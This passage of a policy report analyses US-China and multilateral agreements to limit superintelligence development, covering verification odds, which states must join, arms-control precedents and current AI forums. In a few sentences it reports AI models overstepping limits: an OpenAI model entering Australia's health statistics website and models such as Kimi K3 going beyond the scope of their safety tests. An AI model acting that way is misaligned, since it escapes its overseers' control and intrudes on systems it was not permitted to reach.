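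where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *P* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from cheating successfully. To deter cheating, *p* has to be at least *G / (G + P)*. If the penalty is three times the gain, a 25% chance of detection is enough. If the two are equal, it takes 50%.

Several weak methods can reach such figures together. If three independent checks each have a 40% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one catches it is 78%. In practice the checks would not be fully independent, because a state that can silence its engineers can also falsify its electricity records.

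Superintelligence makes the calculation harder. If a leader thinks that winning secretly would be worth nine times any possible penalty, deterrence requires a 90% chance of detection. Current methods probably can't detect cheating by a determined state that reliably. A leader who doubts that anyone could control a superintelligence would see much less to gain from cheating, and modest checks might be enough to deter them.

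Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to respond. A 90-day run leaves little time if inspectors need two months to gain entry. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address what should happen after inspectors find a violation. The most believable penalty is that the other country would resume its own development. That threat is stronger coming from the US, which is ahead, than from China, so Chinese negotiators may want a different penalty written into the agreement.

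False alarms are likely too. If inspectors screen 1,000 innocent sites and wrongly flag 1% of them, they will have ten false alarms to investigate. Short-notice visits could clear up most of these cases. If the agreement doesn't allow such visits, each government will have to either ignore the warnings or use evidence that is probably wrong to accuse the other of cheating.

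## Deciding which other states to include and when

The number of states a negotiation needs depends on what the agreement is for, and each additional state makes agreement harder. The United States and China could open an incident channel on their own, but a lasting cap on the world's training runs would require the cooperation of the other states that make the chips and host a growing share of them.

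### Whom each agreement needs

A state has to take part from the start if it could make the agreement fail by staying out. The US and China meet that test for almost every agreement. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

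The remaining tenth still matters. If about a tenth of the world's 20 million frontier chips are also outside the two countries, those two million chips would be roughly six times what a 90-day run of 10²⁷ operations would need. They are now split among many owners, so nobody could easily gather enough for such a run. But in May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the US announced a 5,000 MW data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which at full size would draw eleven times as much power as that run. The US government licenses the chips that go there, so for now it could extend a cap to the Gulf by itself.

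| Agreement | Needed from the start | Needed later for full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | US, China | Any state whose networks a runaway system could enter |
| Testing methods | US, China | Britain, Japan, Singapore and others with testing institutes |
| Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state groups | US, China | France and other states whose companies publish capable models |
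| Human control of nuclear weapons | US, China, Russia | The other nuclear-armed states |
| Cap on training | US, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | Gulf states and other hosts of large data centres |
| Halt on superintelligence | The same as for a cap | Every state where someone could hide a large site |

The supplier states join the talks early because inspectors can follow a chip from the factory only if the factory's government lets them in. TSMC is in Taiwan and ASML is in the Netherlands. Two of the three companies that make the special memory for AI chips are South Korean, and Japanese companies supply much of the chipmaking machinery and many of the chemicals.

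Taiwan is the awkward case because Beijing would refuse to sign a treaty alongside a government it does not recognise. The International Atomic Energy Agency stopped recognising the government in Taipei in 1971 but has continued to inspect Taiwan's nuclear plants under an arrangement that includes the US. Chip inspectors could work in Taiwan on similar terms.

Russia has few advanced chips, so a cap could start without it. Russia matters more to a promise about nuclear weapons, because it has the largest arsenal not covered by a promise to keep people in control of nuclear decisions. The US, Britain and France made that promise in 2022, and China joined the US in a similar statement in 2024.

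Most states build no frontier models and supply no essential parts, but they could still be harmed, as Australia found when an OpenAI model entered its health statistics website. These states have a strong claim to be warned, and warning them does not require giving them a seat in every negotiation. Washington and Beijing could each promise to alert any country when one of their companies' models has entered its networks.

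Each extra participant makes agreement harder to reach, and the effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose every government has a 95% chance of accepting a particular text, independently of the others. Two governments would both accept it 90% of the time. All 21 members of the G20 (19 countries, the European Union and the African Union) would accept it 34% of the time, and all 193 members of the UN about once in 20,000 attempts. In practice, diplomats remove whatever any government refuses until everyone can sign, which is why large conferences often produce agreements that contain very little.

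### The two leading powers first

If Washington and Beijing settle the main terms before inviting others to join, the hardest bargaining involves only the two parties that control most of the compute. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that hopes for any global approach rest on these two. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, Dylan Welch expected little from the September summit but argued that the two leaders should build channels they will need later. Welch lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models that went beyond the intended scope of their safety tests this year, so Beijing also has an accident to discuss.

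The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed this order. In August 1967 the US and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. States without nuclear weapons then won several changes, including a commitment by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament and a review of the treaty every five years. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968.

Many governments still resented the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Konrad Adenauer, the former West German chancellor, called it "the Morgenthau Plan squared", after an American wartime proposal to strip Germany of its industry. West Germany did not ratify the treaty until 1975. France and China stayed out until 1992, and India never joined and built its own bomb. Other states could likewise resent a two-power deal on superintelligence, and delay joining or refuse, if it required them to stay permanently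 behind.

Allies have also been left out of negotiations that affected their security. In October 1986 President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, nearly agreed in Reykjavik to abolish ballistic missiles or even all nuclear weapons. Western Europe relied on American missiles for its defence, but nobody had consulted its governments. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, flew to Camp David the next month to get assurances.

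The economist García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, expresses the present version of this fear. By "N-2" she means every economy except the two largest in AI. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen endorsed pacing AI on 16 September, and eight EU states backed a call at the UN for control of frontier models. García Herrero thinks neither made any difference to the Trump–Xi summit, because Europe has "no seat at the AI table". She expects the US and China to manage their own incidents while Brussels regulates products that Europe does not make.

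She is right about the summit, but she underrates Europe's leverage over a training cap, because Dutch cooperation would be essential to counting new chips. Washington could reduce the resentment by copying a 1980s arrangement. While American and Soviet negotiators discussed missiles in Europe, a NATO group met regularly to hear about the talks and comment on American positions. The allies had no veto, but they usually heard about proposals before the press reported them. A similar group for AI should include Japan and South Korea.

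### Allies first

Starting with allies would let the US and its partners agree on rules, combine their control over chips, and then make China a joint offer. A rival could not easily play the partners off against one another, and Washington would not have to persuade them to accept the deal afterwards.

NATO tried this in December 1979, when its members agreed both to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe and to offer Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. The Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983 as the first missiles arrived, and returned in 1985. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The combined pressure probably helped, although Gorbachev's rise to power mattered at least as much. The process included a very tense period in the early 1980s and took eight years,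 which would run to December 2034 if it started now.

The other weakness is that the rival may see the coalition as an attempt to contain it. Beijing already sees American plans this way, as its response to Amodei's September essay showed. Pax Silica, the largest American-led group on AI, would do little to change that view. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals, and it has 24 signatories, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands. At its June 2026 summit, the US and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-driven growth. Tanner and colleagues report that experts at a July meeting worried that Pax Silica and China's new AI organisation would together divide the world into two camps.

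The camps are not yet exclusive, since Kazakhstan joined both within a month. At the same July meeting, participants said many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models, after the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Allies that fear losing this access have reason to hedge, which makes them less dependable partners in a joint offer to China.

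### Everyone at once

A negotiation open to all states from the start leaves developers fewer places to move to, and governments may be more willing to obey rules they helped write. The main precedent for this approach is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. More than 35 states negotiated it in Geneva. The rules required consensus, so India was able to block the final text. Australia then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

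The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never taken effect because it requires ratification by all 44 states that had nuclear reactors at the time and took part in the talks. Nine have not ratified, including Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, in the 25 years after 1998 only North Korea tested a nuclear weapon.

An AI agreement could avoid this problem by taking effect once states with a set share of compute have ratified it, instead of a set number of states. The Kyoto Protocol had a similar rule and took effect once 55 states had ratified it, including industrial countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions. On the UN panel's figures, the US and China could meet a 90% compute threshold by themselves, and either could block the agreement. At 95%, they would also need states with about half of the remaining compute, which would give the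 middle powers some influence without giving any one of them a veto.

Inviting every state also shifts discussion from superintelligence toward helping countries develop AI. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its first global dialogue on AI in July. Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A minister whose country has hardly any AI industry has good reason to ask for computers and training before discussing superintelligence, but that request can take up most of a two-day meeting.

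### The forums in late 2026

No existing forum can stop a company from training a model. The table shows what each one can do and where the two leading powers stand.

| Forum | What it can decide | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20, including the proposed Manchester Compact | Declarations by consensus, with no legal force | Member, opposed to robust AI regulation | Member, in favour of keeping AI under human control |
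| UN scientific panel | The content of its own reports | Voted against it | Voted for it |
| UN global dialogue | Nothing binding | Objected to it but attended | Supports it |
| AI summits since Bletchley | Voluntary declarations and company pledges | Signed some | Signed some |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Shared testing methods | Member | Not a member |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Its members' joint programmes, standards and perhaps rules | Not a member | Founder and host |

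**The Manchester Compact.** Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027, and IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reports that the summit will be in Manchester. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails that Andy Burnham wants in the compact. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

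Burnham warned about AI that improves itself without human direction, so he has brought G20 governments closer to the subject of superintelligence than the September texts did. But the guardrails do not specify what a government should do if a developer cannot meet the first one. A compact that specified this, even by requiring only a pause and an explanation, would be much more useful than another statement that humans should stay in control.

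Xi has used nearly the same words about human control, and Trump accepts some guardrails, so both might sign the first item. Independent checks will be harder to agree on. An American order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Washington could probably accept voluntary checks by its own experts. As of 5 December, neither power was known to have publicly endorsed the compact. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both.

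Britain has also weakened its own position. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, so other governments can ask why they should accept checks that Britain has not yet made compulsory at home. The first test will come soon, because the UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit.

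**The UN bodies.** In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Only the US and Paraguay voted against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the American delegate as calling the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's role. China's delegate supported the panel and wanted it to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

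The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (2026) describes the panel's mandate as strictly scientific and non-political. The panel's chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose to make no policy recommendations. This makes the panel more useful to rivals. American and Chinese scientists both sit on it, and negotiators could use its definition of loss of control without having to accept one written by the other side.

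The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is for exchanging practices and building common approaches, according to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries at the first session in Geneva and lists broad themes such as human rights and closing the gap between countries. The US sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The second session is in New York in May 2027, and the dialogue has no mandate to meet after that.

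The US and China both signed the Bletchley declaration at the 2023 AI summit in Britain. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement, but the US and Britain refused. More than 80 countries, including the US and China, endorsed a general declaration in New Delhi in February 2026. Each host chooses the agenda, and hosts after Bletchley gave increasing attention to investment and development. Switzerland is due to hold the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

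Ten governments launched a network of AI testing institutes in November 2024 so that the institutes could work together. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its engineers have tested the same systems in several languages to see whether their results match. The members can recommend a testing method but cannot require a company to use it. China is not a member, so nobody has tried the methods with Chinese engineers, who will most need to trust them.

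Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In November Xinhua reported that the organization had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify the agreement.

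According to the law professor Magliveras (2026), the organisation's agreement limits it to civilian AI, so it cannot deal with weapons. It can coordinate its members' rules and technical standards, and Magliveras thinks it could adopt binding principles without a new treaty. Two-thirds of the members must be present for a council quorum. The council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of those voting. If all 38 founders ratify, 26 would make a quorum and 18 of them could carry a decision. In theory they could outvote China, but few would want to because it is the host.

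The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so the organisation can start quickly but might have few members at first. No Western state has joined. Participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments, but they were speaking within days of the signing. A better test would be whether China can use it to bring dozens of countries into an incident-reporting system it has first agreed with the US.

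### Whether wide forums produce only declarations

The record since the Bletchley summit supports the view that large forums are a waste of time. Governments have signed a series of texts in favour of safe and trustworthy AI, but none has required a developer to stop anything. If superintelligence is two or three years away, officials who work on the next declaration will have less time for the talks that might matter.

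The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that a wide forum can write detailed rules and check them. About 40 states negotiated it in Geneva through the 1980s and finished in 1992. It bans a whole class of weapons, requires members to admit inspectors to commercial chemical plants, and lets a member demand an inspection of another at short notice. Nearly every country has joined, and by July 2023 members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

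The wider negotiation on chemical weapons took more than ten years and needed help from a smaller group. In June 1990 the US and the Soviet Union, which held most of the world's chemical weapons, agreed to stop making them and to destroy most of their stocks. After that, the wider negotiation had a realistic chance of success. Tanner and colleagues report on experts who took a similar view of AI, doubting that the UN would achieve much of substance unless the US and China cooperated on particular problems.

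General declarations have also had practical results. The Bletchley summit led governments to commission a regular scientific report on AI safety, and Britain and the US announced their testing institutes that week. The objection is a good reason not to wait for a wide forum to limit superintelligence, but it does little to justify staying away from one, because a ministry can send a few people to Geneva or New York while its senior negotiators talk to the other power.

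### What a middle power can do now

Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands and similar states can make it easier for Washington and Beijing to reach a deal, though they cannot bring one about on their own.

The simplest contribution another state can make is to host talks. Finland and Austria took turns hosting the SALT negotiations, and their neutrality let each superpower attend without seeming to visit the other. A host can also put an item on the agenda that neither rival wants to raise first. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker in September. Chinese officials may doubt this, since Britain is a close American ally and its testing institute works with American companies. But Britain got both powers to sign a declaration at Bletchley and has its own AI dialogue with China.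 Singapore or Switzerland might be a better place to discuss a halt.

Middle powers can **pool testing** without anyone's permission when a model's weights are public, as those of many Chinese models are. To test the leading American models, they need the companies' consent, which Britain's institute has often obtained. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. In July the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to share testing resources. A country such as Singapore could join both efforts and run the same test on an American and a Chinese model. The United States and China would then each have a result that did not come from the other.

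Other states can also **supply inspectors**. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the Geneva disarmament conference set up a group of scientists to work out how countries could share seismic data to detect nuclear tests. The group held its first worldwide trial in 1984 and had begun two more by the time governments agreed on a complete test ban in 1996. The treaty's monitoring network grew out of the group's work. By IFP's count, a middle power that hired and trained 50 people to work on AI verification would roughly double the field, and its science ministry could probably afford it.

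The riskiest option is to **make chip access conditional**. The Dutch government could license ASML's machines only to factories that record the serial number of every AI chip they make. South Korea could require buyers of its advanced memory to register their data centres. If these conditions applied to American and Chinese buyers alike, they would help build the chip register that a training cap needs, though they would not affect chips already in use.

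A state that tried this alone would be exposed to retaliation. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plants, European carmakers warned that they would run out of parts, and the Dutch suspended the order in November. The United States could press South Korea and Japan just as hard, since both depend on American troops for their defence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would have a better chance if they announced the same modest condition on the same day. A rule that buyers must keep a record of their chips, and show it to inspectors only once an agreement exists, would give China or the United States little excuse to retaliate.
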